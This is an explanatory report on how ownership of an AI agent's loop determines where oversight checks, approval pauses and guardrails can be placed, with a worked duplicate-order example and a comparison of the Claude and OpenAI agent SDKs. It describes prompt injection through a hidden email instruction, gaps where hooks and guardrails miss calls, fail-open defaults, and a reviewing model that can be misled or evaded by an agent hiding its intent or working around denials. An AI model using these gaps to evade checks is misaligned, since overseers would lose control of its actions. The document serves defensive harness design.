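# How ownership of the agent loop determines where oversight can be inserted

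## What is an agent loop, and who can own it?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one. A chatbot that answers a question needs one call to its model, but an agent that repairs software or tidies a shop's order list may need dozens, because it has to look things up, act, and check what its action changed. Well-known examples are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and edit code.

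A model takes in text and produces text, and it has no means of opening a file or cancelling an order. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out the actions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model (or several models) and H is the harness. It splits H into six jobs: presenting observations to the model, assembling its context, controlling the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and verifying and governing what happens. Oversight depends on all six, because everything the last job could check passes through the other five.

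### From the first request to the final answer

The cycle is much the same in most harnesses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, details of the environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, a command or an outside service. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

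A tool call can be very simple. In an example by the programmer Simon Willison, the model ends its reply with a short tagged request for the weather in San Francisco. The harness extracts the request, probably by basic pattern matching, runs the weather function and puts the result, 61 degrees and partly cloudy, into the next prompt.

Each new prompt in Codex contains the entire previous prompt, so the history keeps growing. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle in one call. When the history passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, a process called compaction.

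Commands and code that the model requests often run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer system. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* assigns the loop, model calls, tool routing, approvals and run state to the harness, and file changes and command execution to the sandbox. A sandbox may not cover every tool the agent uses. The Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside tools) run outside the sandbox and need their own guardrails, or automatic checks.

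The remaining piece is the session log, the stored record of model calls, tool calls and results. It may be on the same machine as the harness or elsewhere. Anthropic keeps the harness, sandbox and log separate in its hosted service.

### Three duplicate orders

Suppose a checkout fault at an online shop has duplicated three orders, worth $40, $90 and $1,200. An employee asks the shop's agent to cancel the duplicates. The shop requires a person to approve any cancellation above $500. The agent has one tool that searches the order system and another that cancels an order when given its number.

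On the first pass, the model calls the search tool, and the harness returns three order numbers with their amounts. The model then proposes to cancel the $40 order. The harness finds that the amount is under the limit, sends the cancellation to the order system with the shop's credentials, and adds the confirmation to the history. The harness handles the $90 order in the same way.

For the $1,200 order, the harness sends the model the full history, including the two confirmations. The model returns a call to the cancellation tool with the third order number. The harness looks up the amount, finds that it is above $500, and halts before cancelling the order. During this halt, called an approval pause, the employee reviews the order. If she agrees, the harness runs the cancellation and returns the confirmation to the model. If she refuses, the harness returns her refusal as the result of the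 call. The loop then runs once more, and the model writes its closing message.

The call in this pass carries an order number but no price, so a check that reads only the call cannot apply the $500 rule. The check must get the amount from the order system or from the earlier search result. Taking it from the model's description would be unsafe, because a mistake or a planted instruction could turn $1,200 into $120.

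*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder case of the same kind. A user asks a shopping agent to reorder a shirt. The agent finds the shirt in the order history and puts it in the cart, then opens recent emails to get a verification code for the checkout. One email is an advertisement with a hidden instruction to buy a different product. The agent's purchase call is well formed, and nothing in it shows that the product number came from the email rather than the order history. A check can detect this only if it can trace the data back through the earlier steps.

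### Where a check can sit

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) states that a check can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits. The loop has seven such points.

| Point in the loop | What passes there | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Context going in | The prompt, before each model call | The employee's request, the $500 rule, earlier results |
| Model output | The reply, with as much reasoning as the model's provider releases | A stated plan to cancel all three orders |
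| Proposed tool call | Tool name and arguments, before anything happens | "Cancel", with the number of the $1,200 order |
| Execution | The effect of the command or service | The change in the order system |
| Returned result | The tool's output, before it enters the next prompt | A confirmation, or a customer's note with a planted instruction |
| Compaction | The old history and its replacement | The $500 rule, which the summary may or may not keep |
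| Stopping or handing over | The final answer, or the transfer to another agent | "All three cancelled", which may or may not be true |

Published lists divide the loop differently. Summers and colleagues count three points where existing defences intervene: before the model receives its prompt, before a tool runs, and after the tool returns. Microsoft's guardrails for Foundry, its platform for building agents, support four: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has eight, from agent startup to shutdown, with separate points before and after each model call.

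None of these three lists has a place for compaction, which is a gap. Anthropic warns developers that compaction may drop specific instructions from early in a conversation. If the shop states its $500 rule only in the first message, a long run could continue without the rule in the prompt. A check on the next prompt would cover only the shortened history, with no original to compare it with. Anthropic's toolkit for developers therefore has a hook at this point (code that the harness runs at a fixed place in the loop), which can save the full transcript before the summary replaces it. Codex now uses an OpenAI service for compaction that returns part of the shortened history in encrypted form, so whoever runs the harness may still be unable to read all of the history the model receives.

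Execution has its own row because a proposed call may not specify its effects. If the shop's agent could also run scripts, it might propose "run cleanup script", and the cancellations would happen inside the script. A check on the call would then cover only the script's name, not the cancellations.

The order of the checks also matters, partly because of cost. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for harnesses, first filters incoming content, then tests whether the agent has the privilege to make the proposed call, and only then uses a second model to judge the call's safety. This avoids spending money to judge calls that a simple rule has already rejected. It also filters each tool's output before adding it to the history. For the shop, this order would mean comparing the amount with $500 before using any model to judge the call.

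The last point in the table covers more than the closing message. The loop can also end at a limit on turns or spending. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the model in OpenAI's toolkit can also hand the task to another specialist agent, and the loop then continues with that agent. A check that applied only to the first agent would not cover the new one.

The session log runs alongside all seven points and can record something from each, which makes it the best single source for working out afterwards what an agent did. It stops nothing by itself, and a reviewer who reads in it that the $1,200 order has gone out is too late to stop the order.

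### Seeing, blocking and changing

The usefulness of a place in the loop depends on what its holder may do there. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, written for users of a Python toolkit, offers five outcomes for a check: allow, block, redact, retry, or defer for approval. Microsoft's specification has allow, warn, deny and escalate. Together, these outcomes draw on three powers: seeing what passes, blocking it and changing it. A warning requires only seeing. Denial requires blocking, as do deferral and escalation, which block until somebody decides. Redaction requires changing what passes. A retry combines blocking with a new message to the model.

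A hook can block an action only if the harness waits for the verdict. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, rules out hooks that let the action proceed during evaluation. The owner of such a hook could see the $1,200 cancellation but not stop it. OpenAI distinguishes two ways to use the wait. Guardrails automatically validate input, output or tool behaviour, while human review pauses the run until a person or a policy approves or rejects the action.

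Blocking a call does not end the run. When Anthropic's harness denies a call, the model gets a rejection message as the result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The new approach may be acceptable, or it may be a way around the rule. Summers and colleagues designed their system to help the model find an acceptable one. When it blocks a call that breaks a policy, it returns the reason, the relevant records and the sources from which the model may build a proper call. Across four benchmarks of agent safety, the success rate of attacks fell from 30–74 per cent to 0.2–14 per cent, and the agents completed up to 12.7 per cent more of their tasks. The policies were based partly on hand-picked examples for known tasks, so the gains would probably be smaller with rules written for unknown tasks. Still, the result is good evidence that blocking works better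 when the party that blocks can also add information to the model's context.

The power to change is the most far-reaching of the three, and it can support oversight or undermine it. A party that can remove a planted instruction from a tool's result can also remove a warning. If it can also alter the session log, the log may no longer match what happened. Anyone relying on a check therefore needs to know who else can change the data it reads.

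### Four meanings of ownership

Three kinds of party have an interest in the agent loop. The provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains or serves the model. The developer is the organisation that builds an agent on that model and uses it, which here is the shop. Everyone else is a third party, such as an auditor, a researcher, a regulator, a security firm, or the customer whose order the agent cancels.

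"Owning the loop" could mean writing the harness, running it, holding the credentials it uses, or hosting the model. One company may do all of these, but they are often split among different parties.

Whoever writes the harness decides where hooks exist. Whoever runs it chooses the settings, can stop the process and can read what goes through it. With Codex, these can be different parties. OpenAI writes the harness and publishes its source code, so another company can run it on its own machine and rewrite any part of it. That company can also connect it to any model service with a compatible interface, because the model's address is a setting. A company that runs a closed program must rely on the hooks the writer provided. The word "owner" suits the party that runs the harness and can change what it does, since that party can insert a check without asking anyone, within any limits the writer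 has set.

Credentials are the keys and tokens that let the agent act on other systems. OpenAI advises developers to give the sandbox only narrow credentials and to keep authentication, audit logs and human review in the harness, outside any one container. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a separate proxy fetches some keys from a vault so that even the harness never handles them. Credentials give the shop a check that does not depend on the loop working correctly. If the agent's key does not permit cancelling orders above $500, the limit holds even when the harness fails to pause.

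The model's host always keeps some control. When Codex calls OpenAI's servers, the server sets the order of the system message, the tools and the developer's instructions in the prompt. It alone also sets the content of the system message, which has the highest priority. So a company that wrote its entire harness would still not control the whole prompt. The host also decides how much of the model's reasoning to release.

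### Four arrangements

In a developer-written loop, the developer calls the model's programming interface directly and writes the harness. This was the original arrangement. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), when the company opened Claude to developers in 2023, the interface took in a prompt and returned a completion, and the customer built the rest.

An agent SDK (software development kit) is a harness that a provider supplies as a library for developers to run inside their own applications. Anthropic's SDK, described in its *Agent SDK overview*, runs the same program as Claude Code in a process the developer operates.

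An orchestration framework is a toolkit for building loops and connecting several steps or agents, usually with a choice of models from different providers. LangChain and LlamaIndex are examples, and *AgentTrust* (2026) describes the callbacks developers can use to attach checks to them.

In a provider-run loop, the provider operates the harness as a service. The developer sets the task, tools and rules, then receives events and results. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes one such service, which runs the Codex harness on OpenAI's side. Anthropic sells another, called Managed Agents.

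| Arrangement | Writes the harness | Runs the harness | Holds the credentials | Hosts the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-written loop | Developer | Developer | Developer | Provider |
| Agent SDK | Provider | Developer | Developer | Provider |
| Orchestration framework | Framework's maker, with the developer | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | One or more providers |
| Provider-run loop | Provider | Provider | Provider's vault, or the developer for tools it runs itself | Provider |

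Developers have a practical reason to move down this table, since a harness must be tuned to its model and retuned as models change, and they would rather not do that work themselves. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it neared the end of its context window, so the company added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer behaved this way, which made the resets unnecessary. But moving down the table can make the harness harder to inspect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* notes that providers' SDKs often limit visibility into the harness, while frameworks that work with any model often don't make full use of the strongest models' abilities.

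Real systems also mix the rows. *Harnesses*, from the cloud company Cloudflare, lists ways to run Claude Code, Codex and several independent harnesses on Cloudflare's infrastructure, so three different firms can write the harness, operate the machine and host the model. With a self-hosted sandbox, a provider runs the loop while the commands execute on the developer's computers. In many developer-written loops, the developer runs the loop while a provider executes some of the tools. If the shop switches on Anthropic's web search, which runs on Anthropic's servers, one request from the shop's harness can set off several searches. The model reads each result and decides whether to search again before any reply comes back to the shop.

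## What can be checked when the developer writes the loop?

A developer who calls a plain model interface has to write the loop, so they can put a check anywhere in it. Anthropic describes the basic version as a single "while" loop. The pseudocode below extends that loop for the shop with the three duplicate orders, adding a check at each of the seven points.

```
history = [shop_rules, request]
repeat up to 100 times:
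    if too_long(history):
        history = check_summary(history, summarise(history))  # compaction
    prompt = check_context(history)                           # context going in
    reply = call_model(prompt, tools)
    check_output(reply)                                       # model output
    add reply to history
    if reply has no tool calls:
        return check_ending(reply, log)                       # stopping
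    for each call in reply:
        verdict = check_call(call, log)                       # proposed tool call
        if verdict is ASK:
            verdict = ask_person(call)
        write call and verdict to log
        if verdict is ALLOW:
            result = run(call, key_for(call, verdict))        # execution
        else:
            result = "refused, because ..."
        write result to log
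        add check_result(result) to history                   # returned result
return "stopped: limit reached"
```

### The $1,200 order in the loop

On each pass, `check_context` confirms that the shop's rules are still in the prompt. When the model proposes to cancel the third order, `check_output` stores the reply. `check_call` looks up the order number in the order system, finds an amount of $1,200 and returns ASK. The employee sees the order system's record of the order and approves the cancellation. The loop logs the call and her decision before it acts, so there would be a record of the attempt even if it crashed halfway through.

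`key_for` supplies the credentials. The agent's usual key has a $500 limit in case `check_call` fails, so the employee's approval releases a second key that works only once, for this order. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

`check_result` checks the confirmation before the model receives it, and can remove an instruction hidden in a customer's note. When the model writes that it has cancelled all three orders, `check_ending` searches the log for three confirmations. It also has to check why the model stopped. According to Anthropic, the loop can end because the answer is complete, because the reply hit its length limit, or because of a refusal. A harness that treated all of these as success could report the job done while the $1,200 order was still open.

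A reply can contain several tool calls, so the loop has to check every one. If each call were checked only on its own, an agent could cancel fifty $90 orders, worth $4,500 in total, without triggering an approval. `check_call` therefore also receives the log, which it can use to keep a running total.

The compaction check copies the $500 rule into the shortened history. If the summary omitted the rule, the model might not warn the employee that an order needs approval, but the loop would still pause, because `check_call` is ordinary code and does not depend on the prompt.

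### Blocking, recording and failing

The loop doesn't use what `check_output` returns, so that check only records. `check_call` blocks because the next lines depend on its result, which adds delay. For its own guardrails, OpenAI recommends blocking when it would be too costly or risky to start the agent before the check finishes, and running the check in parallel when speed matters more. In the shop, a search can go ahead while a check runs, but a cancellation should wait. Recording is also an easy way to try out a new rule. The shop could log for a week what a $300 limit would have stopped, and then decide whether to enforce it.

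A check can itself fail, for example when the order system does not respond as `check_call` looks up an amount. If the check fails open, a $1,200 cancellation could go through without approval. If it fails closed, the $40 cancellations stop as well, and duplicate parcels may leave the warehouse. OpenAI tells developers of cybersecurity agents to fail closed when a review times out or becomes unavailable. Failing closed also suits any action that is hard to undo, and a developer who writes the loop can choose for each tool whether its check fails open or closed.

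### A fixed rule or a second model

The $500 limit is a fixed rule that anyone can read. It takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it cannot detect whether an order is a duplicate. A person can check that, and a second model given the request, the order and the proposed call often can too.

OpenAI has published figures for a reviewer of this kind, called Auto-review, which has been a feature of Codex since April 2026. A separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox boundary, a decision the user previously had to make. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue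 after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

Tests on known bad actions are more informative than an approval rate of 99 per cent, which could mean either that nearly all the actions were harmless or that the reviewer is lax. On synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3 per cent of actions that came from planted instructions to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure drops to 90.2 per cent when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. A wrongly cancelled order is more like tampering than a stolen password, so the shop should probably plan for a miss rate closer to one in ten than one in a hundred. These tests covered coding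 work, so the shop would need its own tests to know its actual miss rate.

Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees, and they add that the reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intent. Such a model could word its request to look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

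Some of the design is still worth copying. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a compact transcript and the exact request. After a denial, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the turn. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe. Each of these would take a few more lines of code in the shop's loop.

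Rules and reviewers work well together. The $500 rule can send the third order to a person regardless of what the second model concludes, and the second model can judge the smaller cancellations that the rule lets through.

### Thirteen hours of approvals

Human review takes more staff time than any other check. Suppose the shop's agent grows to 200 runs a day with 40 tool calls each, which makes 8,000 calls. If 5 per cent of them need a person for two minutes each, the 400 reviews would take 13 hours and 20 minutes. One person can't do that in an eight-hour shift, so the shop would need either a second reviewer or fewer calls that require review.

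Reviewers under this kind of pressure tend to check less carefully. Trębacz and colleagues describe how Codex users tired of prompts switched to a mode with no enforced limits, approved commands they did not fully understand, or wrote overly broad exceptions. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. A company that sends 5 per cent of calls to a person may therefore get much less than 5 per cent properly reviewed.

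Reducing the share of calls that need human review helps most. At 1 per cent, the load falls to 80 reviews, which take 2 hours 40 minutes. OpenAI recommends narrow exceptions for known safe actions, so that routine requests never reach the reviewer. For example, the shop might skip approval when the order system itself shows two identical orders from one customer within a minute.

A reviewing model would cut the load much further. At the ratios in OpenAI's snapshot, 8,000 calls would produce 576 reviews, of which only two or three would end with a question to a person. The shop would rely on the model for all the rest.

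An approval can also take hours. The harness then has to save the history and the pending call, and resume the same run later. OpenAI's SDK includes this feature, but in a self-written loop the developer has to build it. The loop should also repeat `check_call` when it resumes, because the order may have shipped in the meantime.

### Agentao, a harness built around permissions

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a full harness of this type. The three work at Chinese public-security institutions, and their code is public. A developer embeds Agentao in an application, and it decides on every proposed call from four inputs: the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy. The answer is allow, prompt (ask a person) or deny. It reaches the answer in a fixed order:

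1. Deny any action that fails a set of hard safety checks.
2. In read-only mode, deny any tool that can change something.
3. Apply the denials set for this particular run.
4. Apply the developer's own rules and then the rules of the current mode. The first match decides.
5. If nothing has matched, ask a person if the tool carries a confirmation mark, and otherwise allow the call.

Because the denials come first, a broad permission further down cannot override them. The last step is weaker because it runs any known tool that matches no rule and lacks the confirmation mark, even though Jin and colleagues write that ambiguous cases fail closed. If the shop added a refund tool and forgot the mark, refunds could go out without approval.

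For auditing, the log must record a decision, a start and an outcome for every executed call, in that order. For a denied call, it records a decision and a cancelled outcome. Anyone with the log can then search for calls that ran without a decision.

The paper covers three cases: support tickets, data analysis, and a scheduled digest. In the ticket case, the agent may look up customers and draft replies freely, but it can send a reply only with a confidence of at least 0.9. The model supplies that number as an argument in its call, so a model misled by a planted instruction could supply 0.95. In the digest case, nobody is present to answer a prompt, so the developer sets the permissions beforehand, and a denied operation makes the run fail visibly.

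Agentao demonstrates with these cases that a developer can build permissions and an audit trail into the loop, but it does not establish how well they work. Jin and colleagues did not measure how accurately the permission system decides, how much time it adds or how it affects the agent's success rate, and they offer no formal proof of safety.

### What stays out of reach with a closed model

A closed model runs only on servers that the provider controls or approves, so the developer never gets its weights (the numbers that training produced) or its internal activity, which some monitors read. The reasoning trace is usually missing too. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. The developer can request a summary, which a different model writes, but recent models return an empty field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning by default. OpenAI also withholds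 the text of its models' reasoning, even when the developer passes the reasoning back for the next call. `check_output` can therefore examine the reply and, at most, a summary of the reasoning behind it.

One workaround would be to add a "reasoning" field to the cancellation tool, which the employee could read before approving. On several Claude models, this can trigger a refusal, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists such fields among the common causes. Developers may still ask for a short explanation or evidence. The shop could ask for the number of the matching order, which is more useful because the employee can look it up.

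Closed models can also limit what a harness may change. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a measure against companies that extract Claude's reasoning to train rival models. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the service returns an error if the harness has altered the instructions, tools or messages that came before a piece of reasoning. The developer can choose to drop that reasoning and let the model continue without it.

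The shop can therefore safely clean a tool's output in `check_result`, before the model first receives it. Removing the same text in `check_context` ten calls later would stop the run or make the model lose its earlier reasoning. Compaction code that the shop writes itself has the same problem, and Anthropic offers a compaction service as a replacement.

Tools that the provider runs, such as Anthropic's web search, are another gap. The harness can record the searches afterwards, but `check_call` normally can't block them.

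The provider's own classifiers, programs that screen requests for misuse, run inside the model call. When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the developer gets a category and a short explanation, or sometimes neither. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger some categories. OpenAI began sorting requests by risk when it introduced GPT-5, and it can end an organisation's access if high-risk requests continue after a warning. It also treats its cybersecurity safeguards as separate from any review of tool calls in the application. A developer cannot inspect or adjust these classifiers. The developer also cannot switch them off, which may reassure outsiders.

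### Hosting the model as well

Hosting an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would remove most of these limits. The shop could edit the history freely, attach monitors to the model's internal activity, keep the same version for as long as it liked, and read the full reasoning. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss gives full access to the reasoning text. The training material would still be largely unknown to the shop. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with its data recipe.

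The main drawback is a less capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on 3 December 2026 by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, which is probably the measure here closest to agent work.

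Open models lag further behind in some areas. Barry found a gap of 6–7 months in hacking and security skills (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, so public tests may understate the lag.

For cancelling duplicate orders, a few months' lag hardly matters. It matters more for very long tasks. It also matters more for reviewing, because Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user intended. A developer could compromise by keeping a closed model as the agent and hosting an open-weight one as the reviewer. The reviewer's reasoning would be fully on record, though its reviews might be less accurate.

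Full ownership also removes the provider's classifiers, so nothing screens requests for misuse unless the developer installs a substitute. The developer can even retrain the model to stop refusing.

### Does a self-written loop give the most oversight?

Writing the loop gives the developer the most places to put a check, but the checks in the pseudocode do not exist until somebody writes them. OpenAI warns that applications built on its API or its agent SDK "don't automatically inherit Codex Auto-review", and tells developers to add review and enforcement to their own harness. A bare loop therefore has less oversight than Codex on its default settings, which confine the agent to a sandbox and require approval to leave it. Developers can borrow from the code and policy of OpenAI's reviewer, which are public, but a shop would still have to write its own rules about orders. Writing the loop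 allows the most oversight for a company with the staff to build and maintain these checks, but a small team may well get more from a harness that already includes them.

An outsider is in a worse position, because the developer can remove any check, raise the $500 limit or rewrite the log, and nobody outside would necessarily find out. Agentao's three events per call would help an auditor catch careless gaps but would not expose a dishonest developer, because the same party runs the harness and writes the log, and Jin and colleagues assume that this party is trustworthy.

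With a closed model, an auditor can't read the reasoning even in a complete and unaltered export, because it is encrypted. On several recent Claude models, Anthropic also lets only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked one, use it again. An auditor who replayed the shop's log from an unlinked account would be testing a model without its earlier reasoning, and it might not propose the same cancellation.

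## What do agent SDKs let the developer intercept?

With an agent SDK, the developer runs a loop that they didn't have to write. Their own code can run only at the points the SDK provides, whereas in a loop they wrote themselves it could run between any two lines.

The Claude Agent SDK provides hooks. It uses the same loop as Claude Code, for which Anthropic lists more than thirty events that can trigger a hook. The OpenAI Agents SDK provides approval pauses, as well as guardrails that a developer attaches to an agent or a tool. The table compares the two SDKs at the seven points in the loop.

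| Point in the loop | Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|
| Context going in | Hook on each user prompt, which can block it or add text | Input guardrail on the user's first input |
| Model output | Hook that can change only the text on screen | Output guardrail on the final answer |
| Proposed tool call | Hooks, permission rules and an approval callback | Tool guardrails on function tools, and approval pauses |
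| Execution | Sandbox, or the tool's own code | Sandbox, or the tool's own code |
| Returned result | Hook that can replace the result | Tool guardrail that can replace the result with a refusal |
| Compaction | Hooks before and after | No guardrail |
| Stopping or handing over | Hook that can send the agent back to work | Output guardrail that can halt the run |

### How the Claude Agent SDK decides on a tool call

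When Claude requests a tool, Claude Code checks the call in six steps, which Anthropic documents in this order:

1. Hooks: every hook for this tool runs, and any of them can deny the call.
2. Deny rules: a matching rule blocks the call, even if a hook has allowed it.
3. Ask rules: a matching rule sends the call to the developer's approval callback.
4. Permission mode: this setting for the whole session may approve the call. The `acceptEdits` mode approves file edits in the working directory, and `bypassPermissions` approves almost everything.
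5. Allow rules: a matching rule approves the call.
6. Approval callback: a function called `canUseTool` decides whatever is left, usually by asking a person.

Claude Code enforces the rules itself. An instruction in the prompt can change what Claude tries to do, but according to Anthropic it doesn't change what Claude Code allows. The rules therefore work like `check_call` in the shop's own loop.

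The `canUseTool` callback never runs if an earlier step approves the call. Suppose the shop put its $500 check in this callback, and a programmer later added an allow rule for the cancellation tool to reduce prompts. The check would silently stop running, and the agent could cancel the $1,200 order without approval. The TypeScript SDK prints a warning in some of these cases, but it can't detect allow rules in a settings file. Anthropic recommends a PreToolUse hook for checks that must also cover calls approved by a rule or mode.

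A PreToolUse hook runs after Claude has written the arguments of a call and before the tool runs. It can return four decisions:

- `allow` approves the call, unless a deny or ask rule matches it.
- `deny` blocks the call and can give Claude the reason.
- `ask` sends the call to a person.
- `defer` ends the turn and saves the call, so that the process can shut down and resume later.

The hook can also rewrite the arguments, or return an empty object, which means that it has no opinion.

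When several hooks apply to one call, they run in parallel and the most restrictive decision applies: `deny` takes precedence over `defer`, `defer` over `ask`, and `ask` over `allow`. A team can therefore add a check that another hook's `allow` can't override. But the hooks finish in no fixed order, so if one hook writes the log and another reads it to keep a running total of cancellations, the log may be out of date when it is read.

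The agent normally waits for a hook to return. A hook can instead return an asynchronous output, which lets the agent continue immediately. The hook then can't block or change anything, so Anthropic recommends this only for side effects such as logging and notifications.

Within a company, the people who build an agent are often not the people responsible for its security. Claude Code has a separate layer of managed settings for administrators. Hooks in that layer keep running even if someone disables all hooks in the ordinary settings, and an administrator can also block every hook from the ordinary settings. Security staff could use this layer to install a check that the programmers can't remove, unless the programmers also control the managed settings.

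### When a hook breaks

What happens when a hook breaks depends on how it breaks and where the developer put it. A hook can be a callback, meaning a function in the developer's application, or a shell command listed in a settings file. For the PreToolUse event, Anthropic gives these defaults:

| What goes wrong | Callback in the application | Shell command in a settings file |
|---|---|---|
| The hook crashes | The call goes on to the permission rules | The call goes on to the permission rules |
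| The hook exceeds its time limit, normally ten minutes | Claude Code blocks the call | The call goes on to the permission rules |
| Either of these, with `onFailure` set to "block" | Claude Code blocks the call | Claude Code blocks the call |

If the order system goes down while a callback is looking up the $1,200 order, the outage could stop the cancellation or let it through, depending on how the server fails. If the system hangs, the callback times out and Claude Code blocks the cancellation. If the system refuses the connection, the callback will probably crash immediately, and the call goes on to the permission rules, where an allow rule for the cancellation tool would approve it. The application gets a warning after a crash, but the warning doesn't stop the call.

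Setting `onFailure` to "block" removes this difference, and any hook that enforces a rule should have it. The setting doesn't help when a callback catches its own error and returns an empty object, because Claude Code doesn't treat that as a failure and the call continues. Many programmers catch errors out of habit, which would disable the protection here. For shell commands, exit code 1 is the usual Unix signal for failure, but by default only exit code 2 blocks the call.

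A hook at the end of a run can send Claude back to work, for example if the log doesn't show three confirmations. If that hook crashes, the agent stops anyway, even with `onFailure` set to "block". Hooks may not run at all when the agent reaches its turn limit, because the session ends first. A run that hits the limit is more likely than most to be unfinished, so the shop should check the log again from outside the SDK.

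### Calls that a hook misses

A hook usually has a matcher, a pattern for the names of the tools it covers. Anthropic describes a hook on the Write and Edit tools that keeps Claude from changing a file of secrets. If Claude writes to that file with a Bash command, the hook doesn't run. The shop would have the same problem if its agent could run shell commands as well as use the cancellation tool, because a script could contact the order system directly.

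Permission rules have a similar gap. A deny rule for a folder stops Claude's file tools and recognised shell commands from writing there, but Anthropic warns that a script that opens files itself can still write to the folder. Only a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, blocks those writes. For orders, the shop can use the $500 limit on the agent's key as a backup.

A hook without a matcher runs for nearly every tool call, including calls by subagents, the helper agents to which Claude can hand part of a task. But the developer has to write the hook to infer what a command will do from its text. The hook also doesn't run when content enters the prompt without a tool call. If an employee refers to a file with an @ sign, Claude Code inserts the contents while building the prompt, and a hook on file reading never runs. A deny rule on reading the file does apply in this case.

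Mistakes in a matcher are hard to notice because they produce no error. If the shop's tools come from an MCP server named "shop", the matcher `mcp__shop` covers none of them, because Claude Code treats it as an exact name. The developer has to write `mcp__shop__.*` to cover them all. Anthropic's published hook for the secrets file also misses Windows paths, because they use backslashes. The shop should test each hook by having the agent attempt the forbidden action and confirming that Claude Code blocks it.

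### Guardrails and approvals in the OpenAI Agents SDK

OpenAI's input guardrails check the user's request, its output guardrails check the final answer, and its tool guardrails check individual tool calls. A guardrail that finds a problem can halt the run by raising an error.

When several agents work in a chain, according to OpenAI, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final output. Suppose the shop's front-desk agent hands the task to an order agent, which cancels the duplicates and hands over to a third agent that writes the reply. Neither kind of guardrail would run for the order agent, so any check on cancellations belongs on the tool.

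Input guardrails also run in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have run tools before the guardrail triggers. In the shop, a guardrail that recognised a fraudulent request could halt the run after the $40 order had gone through. The developer can prevent this with a setting that makes the agent wait for the guardrail to finish.

A tool guardrail runs on every call to its tool. Before the call, it can let the call proceed, skip it and send the model a message, or halt the run. After the call, it can replace the result with a refusal. It has no equivalent of Claude's `ask`, so it could reject the $1,200 cancellation but couldn't refer it to an employee.

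Tool guardrails apply only to function tools, which are the developer's own functions wrapped for the SDK. They don't apply to hosted tools, which run on OpenAI's servers, or to the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands or edit files with patches. These built-in tools have the widest range of possible effects. Security products for the SDK can have the same gap. The security company Arcjet sells a check that attaches as a tool guardrail in Python. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* lists hosted tools, MCP, computer and shell tools, and agents used as tools among the things the check doesn't cover.

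OpenAI recommends pausing for approval before shell commands and sensitive MCP actions, so a developer can still stop these calls. But someone has to answer every approval request, and the earlier figure of 13 hours of approvals a day applies here too.

The developer's control also depends on how they connect an MCP server. If the shop connects to its order system from its own process, that process controls approvals and filtering. The shop could instead let the connection run through OpenAI as a hosted tool. The Python sample for the hosted version in OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* sets the approval requirement to "never". That may be reasonable for the sample, which lets a model query a public code repository, but it would be a bad setting to copy for a tool that cancels orders.

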